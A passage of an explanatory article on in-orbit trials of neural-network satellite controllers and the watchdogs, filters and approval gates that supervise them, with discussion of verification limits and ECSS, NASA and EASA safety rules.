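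In orbit, the sensor met both requirements for roughly the first 1,250 seconds. Then the Sun came close to the sensor's line of sight, the network turned the sensor away, and the pointing error rose above 30 degrees. The sensor stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout.

After the flight, the team repeated the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state. The simulated attitude was typically within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences just after big turns. This shows that the simulators were good, but reproducing a flight afterwards is easier than predicting it. Hobbs and colleagues consider exact prediction nearly impossible, because nobody knows the starting state days in advance with enough precision.

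### Gates that only observed

The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the values in the network's intermediate layers to estimate the chance that the network will succeed. The team fitted it to simulated flights, relating those values to whether the satellite then met both requirements. A separate score indicates how much the current situation differs from the simulated flights.

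BetterNet's forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the pointing failed. The other score stayed low, meaning the situation was familiar. Six minutes would be enough to switch to a backup controller or postpone an observation.

But this was an easy failure to foresee. The Sun's path is known years ahead, and a few lines of ordinary code could have calculated when the two requirements would conflict. The harder test for a watchdog is a network that makes a mistake nobody expected, and this network did not make one. A single correct warning also gives no idea of how often BetterNet would raise false alarms. (AFRL says that the watchdog ran during the flight, while Hobbs and colleagues describe evaluating it on flight data, so the published forecast may come from a later run on the ground.)

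According to AFRL, the watchdog and the guardrails ran in shadow mode, meaning that while the network acted, they only recorded how they would have responded. Whitney and Melville had done the opposite with their CubeSat agent.

An advantage of AFRL's arrangement is that the network can be credited with keeping the sensor away from the Sun. With an active filter, the sensor might have stayed away only because the filter kept correcting the network. The disadvantage is that neither gate would have stopped the network from steering the sensor towards the Sun. The satellite's ordinary fault-handling rules presumably still applied, but neither account describes a filter that could overrule the network.

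Shadow mode is also less informative for a filter than for a warning system. If the filter calculates that the sensor should turn 5 degrees further from the Sun, shadow mode logs the correction but doesn't carry it out. A minute later the sensor is still too close to the Sun, so the filter logs the correction again. After an hour the log might hold 60 corrections, when carrying out the first could have made the other 59 unnecessary. Only the first entry in such a series clearly shows what an active filter would have done. Engineers can work out the rest by replaying the flight in a simulator with the filter switched on. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results to future work.

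### 189 approved commands

A third flight had an active gate between the AI and the satellite. In August 2026, Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, announced that its Hivemind software, previously flown on aircraft, had run on a NOVI Space satellite. In orbit, Hivemind directed a group of six satellites, five of them simulated, and balanced requests for images against each spacecraft's battery charge, pointing and condition.

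The gate was SAFE, a framework from the simulation company Sedaro. It includes a predictive model of the satellite and its surroundings, which operators can use to validate a decision before the satellite executes it. SAFE resembles the filters that simulate a manoeuvre before accepting a command. Sedaro had earlier tested it on a NOVI satellite, after six months of development.

Over 24 hours the satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved, or about one every eight minutes. Shield AI does not report how many commands SAFE rejected, which makes it hard to judge either system. SAFE would have rejected only one command if Hivemind proposed 190, but 811 if it proposed 1,000, and the higher figure would mean either that Hivemind often made poor choices or that SAFE was too strict.

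Shield AI also doesn't say in the announcement whether this version of Hivemind was a neural network, so the flight is evidence about supervised autonomy more than about learned control. SAFE and Sedaro's onboard simulators did a similar job in a second experiment, for which Shield AI doesn't mention Hivemind. They raised the rate at which the satellite started contacts through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points, but Shield AI doesn't give the original rate.

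### AstroForge: from shadow mode to command

Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that AstroForge plans to run its AI system, Solo, in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2 before giving it command of another, Autonomy-1, in early 2027. Solo sits on top of deterministic flight software. AstroForge intends Autonomy-1 to complete its whole mission, from the moment it separates from the rocket, without a command from the ground.

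AstroForge says that each spacecraft has two flight computers, one of them a spare that normally stays off, and that the spacecraft turns the flight computers off and enters a minimum power mode when power runs very low. If Solo runs on those computers, this conventional power rule can stop it too.

DeepSpace-2 has not launched. AstroForge's *DEEPSPACE-2* lists the 200-kilogram spacecraft for launch in the fourth quarter of 2026. However, according to Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft*, the spacecraft shares a rocket with a Moon lander called IM-3. By mid-November, NASA's schedule listed IM-3 for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

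The delay could undermine the plan, because the shadow flight is now due at about the same time as the flight it is supposed to prepare for. Shadow mode is useful only if engineers have time to study the results and fix the problems they find. If AstroForge found mixed-up telemetry in March, as Whitney and Melville did on their shadow flight, it would need to correct Solo and test it again before launch. It may have to postpone Autonomy-1 or fly it with little shadow data. Flying with little data would be risky for a mission that, like DART, runs without commands from the ground.

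### What forty minutes can show

The four cases differ in what the AI controlled and in whether anything could overrule it.

| Case | What the AI commanded | What could stop it | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube, from October 2025 | Wheel torques, once a second | Clipped commands, and a monitor that could shut the controller off | About 40 minutes in the published manoeuvres, 15 at most in one run | 13 of 13 manoeuvres completed in the two main tests; the monitor never had to intervene |
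| AFRL's CubeSat, announced July 2026 | Pointing directions | No active gate described; watchdog and guardrails in shadow mode | Within one orbit | Sun requirement met throughout, pointing requirement for about 1,250 seconds |
| Hivemind on NOVI's satellite, August 2026 | Tasks such as imaging and pointing | SAFE, which checked commands before execution | 24 hours | 189 approved commands executed; number rejected not given |
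| AstroForge's Solo, planned | Nothing on DeepSpace-2, then all of Autonomy-1 | Deterministic flight software | Not yet flown | None yet |

Trials this short are good for exposing mistakes that show up every time. If somebody had reversed the signs of InnoCube's wheel commands, as happened with Hitomi's thrusters, the satellite would have turned the wrong way within seconds. The trials also settled a question that had been open until October 2025, by showing that a controller trained only in simulation can work on a real satellite, at least a small one with loose requirements.

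These trials provide very little evidence about rare failures. If each of InnoCube's manoeuvres has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of 13 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹³, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.21. The record is therefore compatible with a network that fails one time in five. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 manoeuvres would take about 3,000 in a row without a failure, or more than 400 runs like the ones in December. If a network lost control once in every 1,000 hours on average, a 40-minute trial would have about one chance in 1,500 of observing a failure.

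More runs of the same kind would also leave out slow changes, such as wheel wear and sensor drift, and the new kinds of turns that operators eventually ask for. InnoCube's network did not have to remove the momentum that builds up in the wheels over a long flight. The team had trained a second network to do this with the magnetic coils, but the job takes more than 2,000 seconds, which is too long for a 15-minute run.

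The gates need their own flight tests. InnoCube's monitor never had to shut the network off, so the published flights contain no example of the shutdown working. Its operators could easily test this, because they set the monitor's limits by command. They could lower the rotation limit below the rate of an ordinary turn, start the turn, and see whether the controller stops and the satellite stays in contact. AFRL could fly the same network again with the guardrails switched on, which would show whether the corrections logged in shadow mode were the ones the satellite needed.

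## Why standards and testing give fixed rules the final say

Like a fixed rule, a trained neural network with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input, barring a radiation error. The common explanation that fixed rules have the final say because only they are deterministic is therefore mostly mistaken.

The network has no specification that engineers can check it against for every input. The overheating wheel had one. The program had to start the spare wheel after six readings in a row above 65 °C, and an engineer can check the program against that rule. Nobody wrote such a rule for each situation InnoCube's network might meet. The team wrote a reward that favoured small pointing errors, and training produced the torques. The reward describes the overall goal, but it doesn't give the right torque for any particular situation.

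Aviation has the same problem. Aircraft engineers break a requirement for the whole aircraft into smaller ones for each system, until every piece of software has its own. In a 2026 conference paper, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) warns that the resulting requirements may not fully describe a learned model, whose behaviour also depends on its training data.

ECSS's machine learning handbook confusingly calls learned models "stochastic", which usually means random. It also warns that a very large set of hand-written rules can become just as hard to predict if enough of them interact. It recommends special verification for any system that contains machine learning, and for other AI whose logic doesn't fit easily into a decision tree.

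### Why ordinary tests run out

Testing InnoCube's network with only a high and a low value for each of its 39 inputs would mean running 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations. A computer running a million per second would finish in just over six days. With ten values for each input, there would be 10³⁹ combinations, and a computer a billion times faster would need more than two million times the age of the universe to test them.

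A conventional controller also has too many possible inputs to test, but engineers can use its formula to predict its output between tested points. If a proportional-derivative controller gives the right torque for an error of 10 degrees, they know what it will give for 5. A neural network's response can change slope between any two tested points. InnoCube's network has 192 hidden nodes. If each were of the common type that is either on or off, the response could in principle have up to 2¹⁹² pieces, each with its own slope.

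Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, doesn't help either. It is the share of a program that the tests have run, and a single test can run nearly all of a network's program, which is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of the agency's software engineering handbook, says that traditional code coverage does not apply. It asks teams to show that each component of a network affects the output, and to validate the network on data from outside the training and test sets. It also warns that simulated data compounds errors, because the network then approximates an approximation. For example, a simulator left out the slow start of InnoCube's wheels.

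Engineers can run many random simulations and still easily miss rare failures. If a network fails from one starting state in a million, 10,000 random runs have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. ECSS describes sampling methods that improve the odds by steering tests towards likely failures, but a network that passes these tests could still fail in a state they didn't cover.

### What a proof can cover

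Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs at once instead of testing samples. A tool calculates a range that is certain to contain every output those inputs can produce. If that entire output range is safe, the engineers have a proof of safety for every input in the range, including those they would never have thought to test.

A toy network has one input *x* and two nodes, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and its output is *y* = *a* + *b*. Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts *y* between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. In fact *y* never exceeds 1, because the two nodes are never both positive, but the calculation treats them as independent.

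Splitting the range solves this. For *x* from −1 to 0, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. For *x* from 0 to 1, the same holds with *a* and *b* exchanged. This proves the property for the whole range. Branch and bound, a standard technique in the field, is based on this idea. Each node that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Good tools avoid most of the splits, but they can still fail to verify large networks.

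A controller is harder to verify than a classifier, because each output changes the next input. The verification tool has to calculate the range of possible states after every command, and any overestimate compounds. If each step made the range 10% too wide, it would be about 17 times too wide after 30 steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

The test problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to controllers, indicate the scale researchers now attempt. In one, a network sets three torques to control the attitude of a rigid body. The network has three hidden layers of 64 nodes, like InnoCube's, but six numbers describe the body's state, and the problem covers three seconds of motion in steps of a tenth of a second. InnoCube's turns in its two main tests took 44 to 124 seconds. Another test problem, docking in two dimensions, covers 40 seconds.

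Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of property to prove. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. The STARS docking proof covered one of each.

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they scale. The organisers use one standard file format for the networks and another for the properties to prove.

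Engineers have to write down the properties they want proved. This can be easy for a wheel controller, where one property might be that the rotation rate stays below 20 degrees per second. For a flood classifier, they can ask for a proof that the label stays the same if every pixel gets up to 1% brighter or darker, but not that the label is right, because nobody has a formula that identifies every image of a flood. A classifier could therefore satisfy the brightness property and still mistake a wet field for a flood.

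In 2024, ECSS described formal verification of learned models as ongoing research. It said the methods are difficult to apply to anything beyond simple networks and sometimes need more computing power than training. It recommended using them with care and confirming their results by sampling.

### How the heaviest burden moves to the gate

European space standards grade software by the harm its failure could cause, and the handbook applies the same grades to learned models. Grading starts with the function the software serves. A failure is catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or destroy a crewed spacecraft nearby. It is critical if it could end the mission, major if it could badly degrade the mission, and minor if the effect is smaller.

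Software in a function whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to category A, the most demanding, unless the project has a compensating provision, which is a separate means of preventing or limiting the harm. The provision can be hardware, other software or a procedure for operators. If it meets the standards' requirements, the original software drops to category B, but any software used as the provision takes category A. The same rule applies further down the scale.

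| Worst effect of a failure | Network with no gate | Network with a qualified gate | The gate, if it is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical | B | C | B |
| Major | C | D | C |
| Minor | D | D | None needed |

Suppose a network steers an uncrewed cargo ship towards a crewed space station. Without a verified filter that can halt an unsafe approach, the network is in category A. The handbook's guidance covers every category except A, so the project would have no agreed way to show that the network is good enough. With the filter, the network drops to category B and the filter is in category A.

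This trade-off suits the engineers because the strictest requirements apply to the part they know how to verify. The rotation filter described earlier, *a* ≤ 0.5(20 − *ω*), fits on one line, and an engineer can work through its behaviour on paper, whereas InnoCube's network consists of about 105 kilobytes of learned numbers.

The filter also needs a reliable rotation rate, which reduces the saving. ECSS points projects to requirements for stopping failures from spreading between software of different categories. If a category A filter and the controller both got their position data from the same category B navigation software, the design would repeat the mistake made on DART. For category B applications, the handbook suggests limiting what the model and its safety cage share, including power supplies, memory and data connections.

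Under these definitions, gates also lower the network by only one category in total, so adding a second and a third would not bring the cargo ship's network down to C. ECSS notes that even category B software can have safety-critical effects, and recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis. For this, engineers list the ways the model's inputs and outputs could go wrong, without examining its inner workings. The model might give no answer, a wrong one or a late one, or receive too little data, a value out of range or a number of the wrong type. The engineers then trace what each failure would do to the satellite. They can do this before anyone has trained the model. The swapped telemetry columns on Whitney and Melville's flight would count as incorrect input values.

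An operators' procedure can serve as the compensating provision only if the operators have time to use it. Operators whose next contact with the satellite is 90 minutes away cannot compensate for a bad wheel command.

The categories also support the handbook's advice against using one learned model to compensate for another. If a function's failure could be catastrophic, a second network that gated the first one's output would itself be in category A, for which the handbook gives no guidance.

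The categories come from ECSS standards, which customers can write into a contract as requirements, but the advice about learned models is only guidance. According to the handbook, ESA and other space agencies had no finished standards for AI engineering in 2024, and each project had to define its own. A project could still use a second network as a gate, but its engineers would have to persuade the reviewers without the handbook's support.

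### NASA's rule against single causes

NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* lists 12 requirements for safety-critical or mission-critical software. They deal more with the safeguards around a decision than with how the software reaches it. The software must start in a known safe state, reject commands that arrive in a hazardous order, check its inputs and outputs, and be able to put the system into a safe state.

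The most important requirement for a learned controller is that no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard. If one wrong output could fire a thruster towards another spacecraft, the design breaks this rule, however well the network did in tests. With an independent gate, both the network and the gate have to fail before that can happen. The rule doesn't mention AI and applies to conventional controllers too.

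NASA's accompanying coding advice discourages recursion, loops without a fixed length and memory allocation during operation, and calls for a review of code whose branching exceeds a set complexity score. A small neural network can pass these checks more easily than ordinary flight software because its program is short and repetitive, but its complexity is in the weights, which the checks do not measure.

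NASA's chapter on AI explicitly covers learned models. Until the agency's policy changes, the chapter recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority approves a safety case and risk controls. A safety case documents the hazards, the protections against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. The chapter also tells managers to use AI only when they cannot write explicit rules for the job.

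The chapter says that no provable means yet exists to certify AI for safety-critical roles. It still lets projects use AI as safety-critical code if they develop and vet a plan, explain why they need AI, and explain whether anything else will check its actions. NASA therefore leaves open a route that the ECSS handbook does not offer for category A, although a project that took it would struggle to produce the evidence.

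### Aviation's levels measure something else

The ECSS handbook uses a scale of AI autonomy from EASA. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA's 2026 paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information with no link to a decision.

Whitney and Melville's agent would be at about Level 1 in its planned first stage, when it recommends actions for a human to approve. A learned controller that steers a satellite while it is out of radio contact is at Level 3. Adding a verified filter would not change that level, because the levels measure the human's role, but ECSS would put the controller's network in a different category.

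Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes finer divisions, including one within Level 3 based on whether a human can override the system. A satellite in low orbit could move between these two categories several times a day as it passes in and out of contact.

EASA's rules would not bind satellite makers, and they are least developed for the kind of autonomy satellites need. The agency's first proposal, from November 2025, covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that responses to public comments were still pending, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August.

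One principle in EASA's conference paper closely resembles the ECSS exchange. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on that output without such a check.

### The trust gap

In their framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues call the main barrier a "trust gap". Operators don't trust learned controllers because the controllers have had too little testing, and that distrust leaves few chances to test them in orbit.

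Any new spacecraft part faces some version of this problem, but it is worse for learned controllers, partly because ground tests establish less about them and partly because a failure in space is so hard to undo. An aircraft can usually land after a bad test flight, and engineers can then inspect it. Engineers can send new software to a satellite only while its radio and computer work, and nobody could repair Hitomi. Like anomaly detectors, learned controllers also have few recorded failures to train on.

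By the same arithmetic as for InnoCube's manoeuvres, an operator would need about 3,000 hours without a loss of control to show that a controller loses control less than once in 1,000 hours. At one 15-minute run a week, as long as InnoCube's longest, that would take about 230 years. A hundred satellites running the controller continuously would need only 30 hours, but they could all share a weakness that those 30 hours did not expose.

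Operators have narrowed the gap by flying experiments where a failure would matter less, as on OPS-SAT and on Earth Observing-1 after its main mission ended.

A gate that can overrule a network also allows the network more flight time. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the most valuable data comes from near a system's limits, where operators would not let a network go without such a gate. A cut-off ends the test when the satellite reaches a limit, while a filter corrects the command and lets the test continue.

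### The case for more authority on board

In the opinion article *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) is concerned that constellations are growing faster than their operators can hire. Halliwell says AI will soon be able to help, but questions whether the space industry will let it. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports the approval of Starmind, a SpaceX system for AI computing in orbit that would add a million satellites. If each satellite entered safe mode once a year and each recovery took one person an hour, the work would take about 2,740 hours a day, or about 340 people on eight-hour shifts.

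In *Autonomy On Orbit*, Durrett interviews two academics who favour more autonomy. Phillip Cunio of George Mason University borrows the term "fan out" from robotics for the number of machines one person can supervise. With a high fan-out, satellites would largely operate on their own, and a company would need only enough staff to handle the largest number of satellites needing help at once. John Horack of Ohio State University expects autonomy to make missions more predictable and cheaper to insure. The article appears on the website of Kratos, which sells ground systems for satellites and so has an interest in how operators run their satellites.

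Both academics expect people to keep control of the limits. Horack says satellites will be autonomous within boundaries set from the ground, which is close to what a gate provides.

The argument from numbers strongly supports automation, but it supports learned models less well. Starlink already automates its avoidance manoeuvres with classic algorithms. Horack's own example doesn't require a neural network either. When NASA's Compton observatory detected a burst of gamma rays, an automated network alerted other spacecraft, and some turned their telescopes towards it without waiting for a human.

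Long signal delays are a stronger argument for letting AI act directly. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a lander would touch down before instructions from Earth could help it avoid a boulder. Engineers also struggle to write rules for tasks like recognising boulders in camera images, so NASA's advice allows for AI there. Even then, a network could locate the boulders while conventional guidance steered the lander.

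The most persuasive objection to the present arrangement is that caution has its own drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues would rather correct a command or switch to a simpler controller that can continue the mission than enter a safe mode that in effect stops it. Some faults also leave no time for caution. For example, only a learned detector can catch a frozen sensor within seconds when a spacecraft is close to an asteroid. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods cannot.

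This objection supports giving a model authority over particular responses, such as restarting one sensor, but not over the whole satellite, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Horack points out that a telescope that turns towards nothing wastes a little time, while a military satellite that wrongly encourages an attack is "a whole different story".

Giving onboard AI more authority would also make accidents harder to investigate. Cunio wants as full a record as possible. He suggests that investigators examine both the inputs to a satellite's decisions and the results of those decisions, and that operators publish what they learn from incidents. A gate can help by logging each rejected command with the readings behind it.

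### Technical obstacles and institutional ones

Even if NASA and ECSS dropped their restrictions on learned models, engineers would still be unable to specify the correct torque for every input, or to prove that a network like InnoCube's will behave correctly throughout a two-minute turn. Better tools seem likely to make longer proofs possible, but not to provide a complete specification of "flood".

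Even if a tool could prove InnoCube's network safe, the ECSS handbook would offer no guidance on using such a network in a category A role, and a NASA project would still need someone to approve its safety case. Neither agency has settled how much a proof should count. Committees could remove these institutional obstacles without any advance in mathematics.

The trust gap comes partly from physics and partly from operators' choices. Failures in orbit are hard to repair, but operators decide how many satellites to risk and for how long. Recorded faults are scarce partly because satellites rarely fail, but operators could also publish more of the telemetry they have, as ESA did for its benchmark.

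NASA's rule against single causes would rightly remain in force after both changes, because a proof about a network does not cover a broken gyroscope or a flipped bit. Even a controller with such a proof would need an independent check wherever one wrong command could cause a disaster.

A proof also applies to only one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, they need a new proof, while the filter beneath it can stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues expect operators to move from occasional training on the ground to regular updates with new flight data, and perhaps one day to training on the satellite. Each step leaves less time to test new weights before they take effect. With onboard training, they expect safety to rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, so advances in onboard learning could make these checks more important.
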